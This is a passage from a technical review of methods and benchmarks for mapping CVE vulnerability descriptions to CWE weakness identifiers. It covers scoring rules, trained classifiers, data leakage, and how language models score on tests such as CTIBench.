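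Comparing ancestors doesn't give partial credit for every near miss. The project notes that an out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) and the use of a null pointer (CWE-476) are both memory errors but score 0 against each other because they have no common ancestor. The same is true of the integer overflow (CWE-190) and heap overflow (CWE-122) in the C example, so a model that answers CWE-122 when the label is CWE-190 gets no more credit than one that answers cross-site scripting. Hierarchical scoring therefore reduces the penalty for choosing a different abstraction level, but not for choosing a different weakness in a chain. The CWE CVE Benchmark has suggested giving "can precede" links a weight of 0.7 in the path score, which might help with chains, but it hasn't worked this out.

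### The dispute over partial credit

The main reason to give partial credit is that View-1003 produces coarse labels. The H3C router's stack overflow is labelled CWE-787, so exact match gives no credit for the more precise answer, CWE-121, while hierarchical F1 gives it 0.89 along the route through CWE-787. The CWE CVE Benchmark makes the same argument with CWE-79 as the correct answer and CWE-74 as the coarser label. This example is badly chosen, because GCVE's copy of the CWE-79 entry includes a parent in View-1003, so CWE-79 is in that view and NVD analysts can use it. The argument still holds for the many entries that are not in the view.

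The objection to hierarchical F1 is that it gives partial credit to answers one level too specific but also to answers one level too general. Answering CWE-74 when the label is CWE-79 scores 0.8, and swapping the answer and the label gives the same score. A model could take advantage of this by giving answers that are too general.

The invented test of 100 records shows how large this effect can be. The table compares the original model with two that ignore the description, one that always answers CWE-79 and one that always answers CWE-74. The second-to-last column averages hierarchical F1 over all records, and the last column averages it over the five weaknesses with equal weight.

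| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Hierarchical F1, by record | Hierarchical F1, by weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Always CWE-79 | 80% | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Always CWE-74 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The model that always answers CWE-74 never gives a correct label but still scores 0.71, because it earns 0.8 on each of the 80 cross-site scripting records and 0.67 on each of the 11 SQL injections. Averaging by weakness removes most of this credit, since CWE-74 has nothing in common with the other three weaknesses. However, the HCSS proposal averages by record. It calls the result a macro average, which for ordinary F1 usually means an average over weaknesses, so a reader could wrongly think that rare weaknesses count as much as common ones.

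The score for a vague answer also depends on how deep the correct entry is in the hierarchy. If there are *n* levels from the pillar to the correct entry, counting both, answering with the entry's parent gives a hierarchical F1 of (2*n* − 2)/(2*n* − 1). CWE-190 is directly under its pillar, so *n* is 2 and its parent scores 0.67. CWE-787 is on the fourth level, so its parent, CWE-119, scores 0.86, even though MITRE discourages using CWE-119. Risk Based Prioritization showed that some pillars are deeper than others, so the metric penalizes the same kind of vagueness more in some parts of the list than in others, for reasons unrelated to the bugs.

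Some of this reward is reasonable, since MITRE prefers a general label to a specific one that the evidence doesn't support. If a model knows that a bug is one of the direct children of CWE-74 but isn't sure which, answering CWE-74 scores 0.8. Guessing a child scores 1 if right and 0.67 if wrong, so guessing has a higher expected score only if the model is more than 40 per cent sure of its guess. That is an acceptable incentive for a tool whose output people will rely on.

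A scorer could give credit to answers that are more specific than the reference label but not to more general ones. NIST likewise accepts a CNA's entry that is more specific than NIST's own. This rule prevents a model from earning credit with vague answers, but it rewards invented detail. If the label is CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write) and the buffer was on the stack, a model that answers "heap overflow" would get full credit for a false statement. The reference label doesn't show whether the extra detail is true, so someone has to look at the bug.

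A better remedy is to score each kind of error separately. Hierarchical precision and recall already do this when a record has one label: too general an answer lowers only recall, too specific an answer lowers only precision, and an answer on another branch lowers both. Combining them into F1 loses that distinction. Adnan and Kuhn (2026) penalize over-general, over-specific and sideways errors separately in ALPHA, a test of finding weaknesses in Python code. Partial credit of this sort is good for diagnosing what a model gets wrong, but it is much less convincing as a single number for ranking models, because giving the same answer for every record can reach 0.71.

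### What a fair report should include

A score for this task is hard to interpret without the list of permitted answers, the CWE version and the source of the reference labels. The version matters because a hierarchical score depends on CWE's parent links, and MITRE now publishes two versions in parallel. Knowing who chose the labels gives some idea of how many are wrong.

An evaluation should report exact match accuracy and macro F1 as its main results, with the number of records for each weakness. A confidence interval would show how much chance could affect the results. For example, 94 correct answers out of 100 are compatible with a long-run accuracy between 88 and 97 per cent. If records have several identifiers, the evaluation also needs exact-set match, at-least-one match, and ordinary precision and recall. It should give hierarchical precision and recall separately, along with the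 score of a model that always gives the same answer. Separate results for each abstraction level and for records with little information would show where the errors are. Publishing the model's answer to every record would let other people apply a different scoring rule.

The CWE CVE Benchmark's requirements include most of this, and using it could spare researchers from choosing their own rules. The project planned to publish its dataset, a paper and a leaderboard with results from at least three tools in the first quarter of 2026, but its website lists the dataset and leaderboard only as planned deliverables. Its main source of labels, the records that MITRE's experts reviewed for the 2022 and 2023 Top 25 lists, is not public, and the dataset needs a licence that MITRE accepts. The project requires every label to be "known-good", but defining that term is still on its to-do list. Asking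 vendors would be one way to check the labels, though in one relabelling effort the project describes, only 27 per cent of the records sent out for review received feedback.

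## Classifiers trained on labelled vulnerability descriptions

A classifier turns a description into numbers, scores every weakness on a fixed list, and returns the one with the highest score. Its scoring rules come from training on thousands of CVE descriptions that already have reference labels. Most of the models in this section work this way, and some of the simplest do nearly as well as the most elaborate.

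### From words to an identifier

A simple way to turn text into numbers is to count words. The usual version is called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives rare words more weight than common ones:

```
weight = occurrences in this description × ln(all descriptions / descriptions with the term)
```

Suppose 50,000 of the 100,000 descriptions in the training data contain "attackers" and 2,000 contain "heap-based". In the description "A heap-based buffer overflow in the image viewer lets attackers execute code", "attackers" gets a weight of 0.69 and "heap-based" gets 3.91. Most programs also count pairs of neighbouring words, such as "buffer overflow". Each description then becomes a list of perhaps 50,000 numbers, almost all zero.

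Logistic regression scores each weakness by multiplying the weight of each term by a coefficient for that term and weakness, then adding up the results. It converts the scores into probabilities that total 1. Training adjusts the coefficients so that the labelled weakness tends to get the highest probability. If the image viewer record scored 4 for CWE-122, 3 for CWE-787 and −2 for CWE-79, and the list had only these entries, the probabilities would be 73, 27 and 0.2 per cent, and the classifier would answer CWE-122. If labellers had filed most such descriptions under CWE-787, the coefficients would favour CWE-787 instead. CWE-190 is unlikely to be chosen either way, because the record doesn't mention the multiplication.

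A classifier trained on 100 weaknesses can return only those 100, even when a description plainly names another. Before it can return any of the 16 weaknesses that MITRE added in version 5.0, someone must collect examples of them and retrain it.

### Encoder models

Word counts mostly ignore order. "An integer overflow causes a heap overflow" and "a heap overflow causes an integer overflow" get almost the same TF-IDF values, although cause and effect are reversed. An encoder model is a neural network that takes word order and context into account. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. It splits a text into words and parts of words and represents each as a list of numbers, called a vector. It then recalculates each vector from the others in twelve successive layers, so "overflow" gets a different vector after "integer" than after "heap-based". A final layer scores the weaknesses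 much as logistic regression does.

BERT's developers first trained it to guess hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles, so it starts with a general model of English. RoBERTa is a later model with the same basic design but a revised training procedure.

Mosievskiy fine-tuned a RoBERTa model with 125 million parameters on 234,770 descriptions labelled by Claude Sonnet. Mosievskiy first froze the lower eight layers and trained only the top four and the new scoring layer, then trained all the layers more slowly. This two-phase approach was meant to keep the untrained scoring layer from damaging what RoBERTa had already learned. It raised accuracy on held-back records from 87.7 to 88.0 per cent, a gain so small that a different random start might erase it. Training took about four hours on one graphics card.

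Mosievskiy compared the result with TF-IDF and logistic regression on 27,780 test records and 205 weaknesses:

| Model | Accuracy | Top-3 accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.4% | 94.7% | 0.607 |
| TF-IDF | 84.9% | 92.7% | 0.452 |

The lead in accuracy amounts to about 700 records. The much larger lead in macro F1 comes from the less common weaknesses, but even there RoBERTa's scores are uneven. Its F1 was at least 0.8 on 64 weaknesses, which account for about 22,000 of the test records. It was below 0.3 on 32 others, but these had only about 278 test records in total, so one or two answers could change a weakness's score a lot.

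The test was also easier than the real task because Mosievskiy kept only records where Sonnet's label matched the NVD's. This removed most of the vague and disputed descriptions.

CTIBench, a test other researchers built with NVD labels, has no such filter. On 1,000 of its records from 2023 and 2024, the RoBERTa model scored 75.6 per cent by exact match. When Mosievskiy also accepted a parent or child of the label, the score rose to 86.5 per cent. Much of the difference comes from out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787), where exact-match accuracy was only 24.2 per cent because the model often answered CWE-121 or CWE-122, the entries for stack and heap overflows. The model learned to prefer these specific entries from Sonnet, while NVD analysts using View-1003 have to stop at CWE-787. A description that says "heap-based" would justify the more specific answer, but the parent-child rule also counts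 a wrong choice between CWE-121 and CWE-122 as correct.

Mosievskiy notes that the lenient score of 86.5 per cent on one test nearly closes the gap to the 87.4 per cent on the filtered test. But the 87.4 per cent is a strict score, and the lenient rule would probably raise it too.

### Designs that use the hierarchy

The classifiers above treat CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write) as no closer to CWE-122 (heap-based buffer overflow) than to CWE-79 (cross-site scripting). In *V2W-BERT*, Das, Serra and colleagues (2021) tried to use the CWE's descriptions of its entries and the hierarchy that links them. Their program takes a CVE description and the description of one CWE entry. BERT turns each into a vector, and a small network compares the vectors and outputs a confidence score for the match. During training, the labelled weakness and all its ancestors count as correct matches for a CVE description,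 and randomly chosen entries count as wrong ones.

To classify a new record, the program starts with the 34 entries at the top of the NVD's list and picks the one it is most confident in. It then chooses among that entry's children in the same way, and continues until it reaches an entry with no children. Because the entry's text is part of the input, the program can consider a weakness it has seen no examples of.

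The drawback is that it always goes to the bottom of the hierarchy, even when the description supports only a general answer. An old Apple record mentions "multiple buffer overflows" in a font service without saying whether they are reads or writes. *Knowing your weaknesses is your greatest strength* (Simonetto, Oostveen and colleagues, 2026) uses this record as an example of a bug that should stay at CWE-119, and presents a method that can stop there. One classifier first picks one of 28 broad groups, such as injection or memory errors. A second, trained only on that group, then chooses between the parent and its children, with at most six options. Both classifiers take the descriptions as vectors from Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. The researchers had fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

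On 57 weaknesses, the two-step method reached a weighted F1 of 75.1 per cent, against 71.5 for an older kind of neural network. Averaged over ten runs, the older network scored 70.7, Llama with one step 71.5, and Llama with two steps 73.6. These averages suggest that the second step contributed about three-quarters of the improvement, although Simonetto and colleagues attribute more of the gain to Llama than to the second step. The split is uncertain because the one-step results varied a good deal between runs.

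If the first classifier picks the wrong group, the second cannot correct it. Improper input validation (CWE-20) is among the weakest groups, with an F1 of 45 per cent, even though it has the most training examples. The program often labelled these bugs as injection, information exposure or memory errors. MITRE discourages the use of CWE-20, partly because it fits so many bugs, so some of the program's labels may be better than the reference labels.

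In *V2W-LLM*, Wang, Nian and colleagues (2026) use the hierarchy only to decide which entries to keep, and otherwise rely on the entries' text. They fine-tuned Llama 3 to read a CVE description and write the name and description of a weakness in the CWE's style. A separate model turns that text into a vector and finds the nearest of 748 entries. On 16 common weaknesses, macro F1 was 87.6 per cent, compared with 85.0 when they trained the same model to output the CWE number directly. Their own version of V2W-BERT had slightly higher accuracy, 91.4 against 90.2 per cent, but a macro F1 of only 81.1.

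It isn't clear exactly which entries they kept. They say they removed classes and any entries that MITRE doesn't label "Allowed", yet their 16 common weaknesses include CWE-20 and CWE-200, both classes that MITRE discourages for mapping.

### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when information about the test records gets into the training data, so that a model can score well by memorizing. CVE descriptions are prone to this because vendors reuse wording for similar bugs. A random split may therefore put one description in the training set and an almost identical one in the test set.

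Das and colleagues tested V2W-BERT on a random split and on a split by date, training on records up to 2017 and testing on later ones. Their strict score allows one predicted path down the CWE hierarchy, and their relaxed score allows up to 20. Both count a prediction as correct if the record's label lies anywhere on a predicted path, so even the strict score is more lenient than exact match.

| Test records | V2W-BERT, one path | Word counts, one path | V2W-BERT, up to 20 paths | Word counts, up to 20 paths |
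|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random division | 89.2% | 86.1% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| 2018 | 83.6% | 77.5% | 94.4% | 93.0% |
| 2019–2020 | 73.5% | 68.9% | 91.5% | 87.6% |

Mosievskiy dismisses the published accuracy of 94 to 97 per cent as a product of leakage. That objection applies to the 97 per cent, which comes from the random division, but not to the 94 per cent, which comes from the records of 2018. The larger problem is that both figures allow 20 paths, which let even a network using TF-IDF word counts reach 96.7 per cent. With one path, V2W-BERT's accuracy fell by 16 points between the random division and the latest records. Some of that fall is probably due to the removal of leakage, and some reflects new weaknesses and changes in how people write descriptions.

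The problem may also affect Mosievskiy's own results to some extent. Mosievskiy removed all the CTIBench records from the training data but kept others from the same years, and some of these may have similar descriptions.

Simonetto and colleagues found a cruder form of leakage in another team's published data, where the same CVE records appeared in both the training and test sets. They also worried that Llama might have seen their own test records before fine-tuning, so they tested it on 2,777 records published after its release. Its macro F1 fell from 64.8 to 53.8 per cent, but the scores of two older networks that had no such earlier training fell by similar amounts. Simonetto and colleagues concluded that leakage was not the main cause of the drop. The comparison is good evidence that Llama had not simply memorised the answers. It doesn't rule out near-duplicates between their own training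 and test sets, which would have helped all three models only on the original test.

Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, trained on records from 2022 and 2023 and tested on all 36,325 usable records from 2024. Their main model was Phi-3.5-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, small enough to fine-tune in two and a half hours on an Apple laptop chip. It named the reference weakness for 70.9 per cent of the 2024 records, against 67.2 per cent for TF-IDF with logistic regression. It scored 74.2 per cent on a sample of held-back records from the training years.

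Some of Phi's mistakes were the opposite of those made by Mosievskiy's model. For example, one record describes a heap-based buffer overflow in the robotics program RoboDK. The reference label was CWE-122, but Phi predicted CWE-787. The two models had learned different labelling conventions, and each was marked wrong when the reference label followed the other's convention.

### One answer or several

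All these methods usually return one weakness, although a bug like the C example has several. A multi-label classifier can return more than one because it gives each weakness a separate probability and returns every weakness whose probability is above a threshold, usually 0.5. In a single-label classifier, the probabilities add up to 1, and the classifier returns only the weakness with the highest probability.

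Schwengber Kelm, Bockermann and Frochte (2026), in *Multi-Class vs. Multi-Label BERT for CVE-to-CWE Mapping*, compared the two using BERT and two encoders with extra training on security texts. The results for CySecBERT, one of the security encoders, were typical:

| Weaknesses on the list | Macro F1, single-label | Macro F1, multi-label |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 67.7% | 51.6% |
| 47 | 73.6% | 65.2% |
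| 25 | 81.2% | 79.2% |

The multi-label classifier tended to return too many weaknesses. Raising its threshold to 0.9 made it perform as well as the single-label classifier on the list of 25. On the longer lists, its main problem seems to have been having too few examples of each weakness.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether multi-label classifiers are better at chains. Fewer than 1 per cent of the records had more than one identifier, so the models were trained on hardly any examples with several correct answers. For the single-label classifier, the researchers kept only the first identifier in each record. If a record listed CWE-122 before CWE-190, a prediction of CWE-190, the root cause, would be marked wrong.

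The three encoders made very similar mistakes. The most common was predicting CWE-78 (operating-system command injection) for records labelled with its parent, CWE-77 (command injection), which happened with 28 to 30 per cent of the CWE-77 records. Schwengber Kelm and colleagues conclude that the structure of the CWE causes most of the errors and that a better encoder would not help much. But inconsistent labelling would produce the same pattern. All three encoders were trained on the same records, and if CNAs use CWE-77 and CWE-78 interchangeably, no model can predict which one a particular CNA chose.

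When the researchers accepted any answer from the same family of weaknesses, macro F1 on the list of 25 rose from 81.2 to 89.8 per cent. They drew up the families by hand, and other reasonable groupings gave between 84 and 91 per cent. One family includes both CWE-20 and the injection weaknesses, so "improper input validation" would count as correct for SQL injection. On the list of 83, where few entries shared a family, the same rule added only two points.

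### Rare weaknesses

Every classifier in this section does worse on weaknesses with few examples, and leaving those weaknesses out makes the results look better. Schwengber Kelm and colleagues left out weaknesses with fewer than 100 records, and Simonetto and colleagues left out those with fewer than 315.

Dixit and colleagues trained their TF-IDF classifier on only the 100 most common weaknesses, so it misclassified all 3,023 test records with other labels. Phi writes its answer as text and can produce any CWE number, but it was right on only 7.0 per cent of these records. Those correct answers, about 210 in all, account for 0.6 points of its 3.7-point lead over TF-IDF. V2W-BERT also had low accuracy on weaknesses absent from its training data. With one path, it correctly classified 28 per cent of 89 such records from 2018 and 10 per cent of 247 from the following two years. Random guessing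 would get 0.3 per cent right.

V2W-LLM chooses from 748 entries, and Wang and colleagues present this as a remedy for rare weaknesses. They tested it on 13,033 records from 2024. Their abstract gives an F1 of 94.02 per cent for that year, but the detailed results show 86.92 per cent for all the records, and 94.02 belongs to the 25 most common weaknesses in a different dataset. They report accuracy for the 25, 50 and 100 most common weaknesses and for all 220. If each figure simply adds more records to the last, subtraction gives the accuracy for each group:

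| Weaknesses, by frequency | Records | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 11,549 | 10,818 | 94% |
| 26–50 | 858 | 502 | 59% |
| 51–100 | 445 | 155 | 35% |
| 101–220 | 181 | 21 | 12% |

A longer list of possible answers lets the model choose rare weaknesses, but these results suggest that it seldom chooses them correctly. The overall accuracy of 88 per cent is also not comparable with Phi's 71 per cent for the same year, because Wang and colleagues kept only about a third as many records.

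Several teams have tried to compensate for the imbalance without collecting more data. Das and colleagues made extra descriptions by mixing sentences and replacing words with synonyms, which had almost no effect. Simonetto and colleagues generated artificial examples and gave rare weaknesses more weight, and performance fell by 2 to 5 per cent. Schwengber Kelm and colleagues gave rare weaknesses more weight and used fewer examples of common ones, which raised macro F1 by only 0.2 points in a single run. A few dozen descriptions may not contain enough variety for these methods to help.

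### Why word counts do so well

*On Using LLMs for Vulnerability Classification* (Talibzade, Drago and Bergadano, University of Turin, 2025) repeats an earlier benchmark with three kinds of method: simple classifiers trained on TF-IDF features, simple classifiers trained on vectors from language models, and language models asked to classify the descriptions directly. The classifiers trained on TF-IDF features were the most accurate, at 74 per cent. The researchers suggest that CVE descriptions are so formulaic that keywords are enough to classify them.

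Part of this explanation concerns sentence patterns. Many descriptions follow a template in which a type of vulnerability in a product allows an attacker to do something by some means. But templates have become less common. Simonetto, Oosteven and colleagues, in *What Matters Most in Vulnerabilities?*, cite an earlier finding that their use fell from 99.6 per cent of descriptions in 2010 to 58.5 per cent in 2021. If TF-IDF depended on the template, it should have fallen further behind on newer records. The studies that tested by date show no such trend:

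| Study | Test records | TF-IDF | Trained language model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | 2018 | 77.5% | 82.3% | 4.8 points |
| Das and colleagues | 2019–2020 | 68.9% | 71.6% | 2.8 points |
| Dixit and colleagues | 2024 | 67.2% | 70.9% | 3.7 points |

(The figures from Das and colleagues are for an ordinary BERT classifier, which is a closer match to TF-IDF than V2W-BERT is.)

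There is better evidence for the keyword explanation. Descriptions that don't follow the template can still include the words "SQL injection", and Dixit and colleagues found that both their trained models were nearly perfect on weaknesses that descriptions usually name. Simonetto and colleagues also used a language model to reduce each description to its key terms, leaving out details such as the product name. This improved the F1 of encoder-type classifiers by up to 8.88 per cent but helped traditional methods only modestly. That fits the keyword explanation, since logistic regression can give a product name a coefficient near zero, while a vector for the whole description mixes the product with the weakness. In an earlier Turin experiment, Talibzade, Bergadano and Drago (*On LLM Embeddings for Vulnerability Management*, 2025) grouped records by their language-model vectors, and some of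 the groups consisted of bugs in the same product. Labelling each record by its five nearest neighbours gave only 49 per cent accuracy on 125 weaknesses.

The TF-IDF classifier had trained on labelled examples, while the language models it beat in the Turin group's tests were prompted directly with only a generic prompt. Those models were given the same keywords, so keywords don't explain the result. In a test by Dixit and colleagues on a sample of 2,000 records, Phi scored 25.7 per cent before fine-tuning and 68.8 per cent after, and TF-IDF scored 66.2 per cent. Training on labels made far more difference than the choice between word counts and a language model. Classifiers probably learn some labelling conventions this way, such as whether labellers prefer CWE-787 or CWE-122 for a heap overflow.

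On the full 2024 test, Phi and TF-IDF were both wrong on 26.2 per cent of the records. One of Phi's errors was on a flaw in an Nvidia graphics driver. The flaw's description mentions unauthorised access to files and a limited disclosure of information, and Phi predicted CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information. The reference label was CWE-125, an out-of-bounds read, which the description doesn't mention.

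## General language models asked for an identifier

Phi-3.5-mini matched the reference label on only about a quarter of records before Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned it. Larger general models do much better without fine-tuning. When given a description and a plain English instruction, the strongest of them match the label on roughly 70 to 75 per cent of records, about as often as Mosievskiy's small trained classifier did.

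### From prompt to score

The usual prompt has changed little since *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests for language models. *CTIBench* told each model that it was a cybersecurity expert, gave it a CVE description, and asked for the appropriate CWE, a brief justification, and a last line containing only the identifier.

The model writes its response a piece at a time, and each piece depends on the prompt and what the model has already written. The justification comes before the identifier, so it can influence the choice. Reasoning models first write out a long series of intermediate steps. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each piece, and Alam and colleagues set it to zero to make the answers more repeatable.

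A short script then extracts the answer. The script for CTIBench searches for "CWE-" followed by digits, according to Cisco's *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025). For the image viewer's record, a model's response might cite the description's mention of a heap-based buffer overflow and end with CWE-122. The script would extract that number and compare it with the reference label. If the label is CWE-787, the answer scores zero, regardless of the justification.

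How answers are extracted from a model's output can determine its score. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran CTIBench and seven other security tests on ten models in April and May 2026. Google's open model Gemma-4 gave a readable answer for only two of the 1,000 descriptions, and both were right. CTIBench's scoring leaves unreadable answers out of the total, so Gemma-4 scored 100 per cent; counting them as wrong gives 0.2 per cent. Gemma-4 scored 70.9 per cent when prompts and settings were standardised and GPT-5.4, rather than a script, extracted the final answers.

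Less extreme cases are easier to overlook. In the same audit, Cisco's model Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct scored 69.1 per cent with its unreadable answers excluded and 63.6 per cent with them included, while Cisco reports 70.4 per cent. That range is wider than the gaps between most of the leading models.

An answer can also be unreadable because of the model rather than the script. In one response, Llama-3.3 first correctly identified cross-site scripting, CWE-79, but then went back and forth between other numbers without settling on one. Berriche and colleagues counted this as wrong, which seems fair for a task of filling in one field.

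### Memory, lists and retrieval

CTIBench gives the model no CWE entries to consult. *CTIConnect* (2025), a later benchmark in which models look things up, describes this as a closed-book test. The model has to recall both the weakness that fits and its number, which is arbitrary. Integer overflow is CWE-190, but nothing about the bug suggests that number, so a model can understand a bug and still write the wrong identifier. This is less likely with CWE-79, which appears all over the web, than with an entry the model has seen only a few times. The wrong number may belong to another weakness, to a grouping of weaknesses or to no entry.

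A model's memory of CWE also goes out of date. Models learn from many years of text, including old NVD records labelled CWE-264 or CWE-399, which are groupings rather than weaknesses. A model whose training data ended before October 2026 cannot recall the 16 weaknesses that MITRE added in CWE version 5.0.

The prompt can instead include a list of permitted answers, as Mosievskiy did when Claude Sonnet chose among 205 weaknesses. A list makes invented numbers unlikely and can leave out obsolete and discouraged entries, but it may also omit some right answers, as Mosievskiy's did. The names of all 956 weaknesses would fit in a prompt for most current models, but names alone often don't distinguish overlapping entries such as CWE-120 and CWE-122, so the model also needs their definitions and notes.

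Retrieval gives the model those definitions without sending the whole list. A search program compares the description with every CWE entry and adds the most similar ones, for example the top ten, to the prompt. The model then chooses among them. The search step is older than today's models. *Automated Mapping of CVE Vulnerability Records to MITRE CWE Weaknesses* (2023) describes matching CVE text to CWE text with SBERT, a model built to measure how similar two sentences are.

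With retrieval, the model can copy the number instead of recalling it, and the entries are current as long as someone updates the collection. A collection built from version 4.19 would still show CWE-787 as "allowed". The typical failure is a missed candidate. For the sentence about a heap-based buffer overflow in the image viewer, a search would probably return CWE-122, CWE-121 and CWE-787 but not CWE-190, because nothing in the sentence resembles a multiplication. A model restricted to the retrieved entries could not then name the root cause. The program could add the weaknesses that can precede CWE-119, the parent of CWE-787. These include CWE-190, but the description would still give no particular reason to choose it.

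A test is meaningless if the model can retrieve the answer. A model that can search the web may find the NVD's page for the vulnerability, and a model that sees the CVE number may remember the label. For this reason, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) left CVE numbers out of their prompts in *From Description to Score*.

MITRE has been involved in testing a "grounded" model, one that works from supplied reference material. Alec Summers of MITRE and Chris Madden of Yahoo presented the results at VulnCon in April 2025. MITRE's *CWE Videos* page says they compared the tool's answers with the data behind the Top 25 list, which MITRE's experts had reviewed, but it gives no scores. Conference Intel's *Vulnerability Root Cause Mapping with CWE*, an AI-written review of the talk and so a weak source, doesn't give an accuracy figure either. It mentions a score based on the distance between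 entries in the CWE hierarchy, and a cost of $15 for 7,000 CVE records, about a fifth of a cent each. That cost suggests grounding is cheap but doesn't show how much it improves the answers.

### CTIBench and Cisco's results

For the root cause mapping test in CTIBench, Alam and colleagues randomly chose 1,000 vulnerabilities from 2024 that had a CWE label in the NVD, though Mosievskiy dates the records to 2023 and 2024. They scored the models' answers by exact match. GPT-4 got 72.0 per cent, GPT-3.5 got 67.2, Gemini 1.5 got 66.6, the larger version of Meta's Llama 3 got 65.9, and the smaller version got 44.7.

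They chose recent records because the models' training data ended earlier and could not contain the labels. As a check, they also tested the models on records from 2021, which the training data might well have included. Four of the five models did slightly worse on the 2021 records, so memorised labels gave them no visible advantage. The recent records will stop being a safe test as newer models train on newer data. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), a review of security benchmarks, describes a successor called AthenaBench that removes duplicate records and keeps drawing new ones from the NVD.

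*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 models on CTIBench and on Cisco's own newer test of 3,000 descriptions. The descriptions come from 2025 CVE records and from security advisories that GitHub published in 2024 and 2025, and they cover 263 weaknesses. Each score is an average over five runs. The table shows eight of the models, and "8B" means eight billion parameters.

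| Model | CTIBench (1,000 records) | Newer records (3,000) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's 8B reasoning model | 75.3% | 70.4% | −4.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.0% | 68.2% | −4.8 |
| GPT-5 | 72.8% | 70.1% | −2.7 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72.3% | 66.6% | −5.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.2% | 66.1% | −5.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4% | 60.7% | −7.7 |
| Llama-Primus-Merged (8B) | 66.5% | 55.0% | −11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1% | 47.3% | −5.8 |

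The top scores in the CTIBench column are too close to rank reliably. Cisco reports that these models' scores varied by less than one point between runs, but those runs repeated the same questions. A different sample of 1,000 records could easily move a score of 73 per cent by two or three points. On 3,000 records the margin of error is about 1.6 points, so GPT-5's lead over GPT-5-Mini there is probably real, but the difference between GPT-5 and Cisco's model is too small to be meaningful.

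All 17 models did worse on the newer records. Some may have seen CTIBench's records during training, but the drop across every model suggests that the newer set is also harder. Llama-Primus-Merged dropped the most, by 11.5 points. *Primus* (2025) describes a collection of training data for security models that includes reasoning samples made from CTIBench's tasks. If this model trained on those samples, it had an advantage on the older test that it lacked on the newer one. This is only a suspicion, because the larger Primus model in Cisco's comparison fell by just 5.1 points.

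The newer test has its own weakness, because the sample question that Yang and colleagues print includes the CVE number, which Jafarikhah and colleagues deliberately withheld. The question also includes the official name of CWE-79 almost word for word, so the model only has to supply the CWE number.

All the models in Cisco's table have since been superseded, but results from spring 2026 look similar, with Gemma-4 scoring 70.9 per cent in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the NVD on 73.1 per cent of nearly 245,000 records, which is in effect another exact-match score, though Sonnet had a shorter list of possible answers than the models in CTIBench. None of these figures can establish how the models of late 2026 would score.

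The main exception is Sec-Gemini v1, a security model that Google announced in April 2025. Google reported a lead of at least 10.5 per cent on CTIBench's root cause mapping but gave no exact score. Mosievskiy estimated the score at about 86 per cent from a published chart, and put SecLM, another closed Google system, at about 85 per cent. He thinks Sec-Gemini probably retrieves descriptions of CWE entries. If it could also look up vulnerability records, it may have found some of the labels, and its score would not be comparable with those of models tested without retrieval.

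### Why the strong models score alike

GPT-4 scored 72.0 per cent on root cause mapping in 2024, and GPT-5 scored 72.8 per cent in Cisco's later test. The prompts and settings differed slightly, but two years of progress should have produced a larger gap. In Cisco's tests, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by 81.9 to 76.0 per cent on CTIBench's multiple-choice questions about security but scored 0.2 points lower on root cause mapping. Knowing more about security apparently didn't improve the mapping score. The lack of improvement could come from errors in the labels, disputes about the level of detail, or descriptions that don't contain the answer.

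Label errors can lower scores. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, as in the earlier calculation, and some wrong answers match wrong labels by chance, GPT-4.1's 73 per cent would correspond to a true accuracy of about 91 per cent. But the measured gap between two models would still be 76 per cent of the true gap, so the 0.7 points between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Mini would really be 0.9. Random label errors therefore explain why the scores are low much better than they explain why the scores are so close together.

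If Sec-Gemini reached 86 per cent without seeing the labels, then at most 14 per cent of the labels can be errors that no model could predict, and the other models have room to improve. Its score is not evidence for either claim if it looked some of the labels up.

Berriche and colleagues looked for wrong labels by flagging every question on which at least half the models agreed on an answer that differed from the reference label. GPT-5.4, with access to security databases, then checked 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions. It judged the label wrong in 24 per cent of them and right in 65 per cent, so agreement among models is a poor reason to overrule a label. Only 37 of the flagged questions came from CTIBench's five tasks, so this is weak evidence about its CWE labels. The check may also have missed wrong labels there, because GPT-5.4 treated the NVD as one of its most authoritative sources,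 and CTIBench's labels come from the NVD.

The level of detail explains more. Mosievskiy's classifier missed 244 of CTIBench's 1,000 labels, and 109 of those answers (45 per cent) were the parent or child of the label. The share was 42 per cent for Sonnet's disagreements with the NVD, though the two figures aren't independent, because the classifier had learned from Sonnet's labels. If the same applied to GPT-5, about 12 points of its 27-point shortfall would be answers one step away from the label in the hierarchy, and counting them as correct would raise its score to about 85 per cent. This is an extrapolation, because Cisco reports only exact matches.

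Strong and weak models both make this sort of error. Cisco's 2025 report includes a description of a stack overflow in a Tenda router, which is CWE-121 on the full list but CWE-787 in View-1003. Models are asked only for the appropriate CWE, and the prompt doesn't mention View-1003, so understanding the bug better doesn't help them guess which list the labeller used. But a model can learn that from labelled examples, which would explain how Cisco's small model, trained on security data, could keep up with GPT-5.

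Some descriptions are too vague for anyone to classify. Alam and colleagues found that four of their five models became more accurate as descriptions got longer, peaking at 54 to 69 words, then less accurate on the longest ones. They suggest that a long description can match several weaknesses when only one answer counts as correct. The rise is consistent with short descriptions lacking information, but longer descriptions may also come from more careful CNAs, who may choose better labels.

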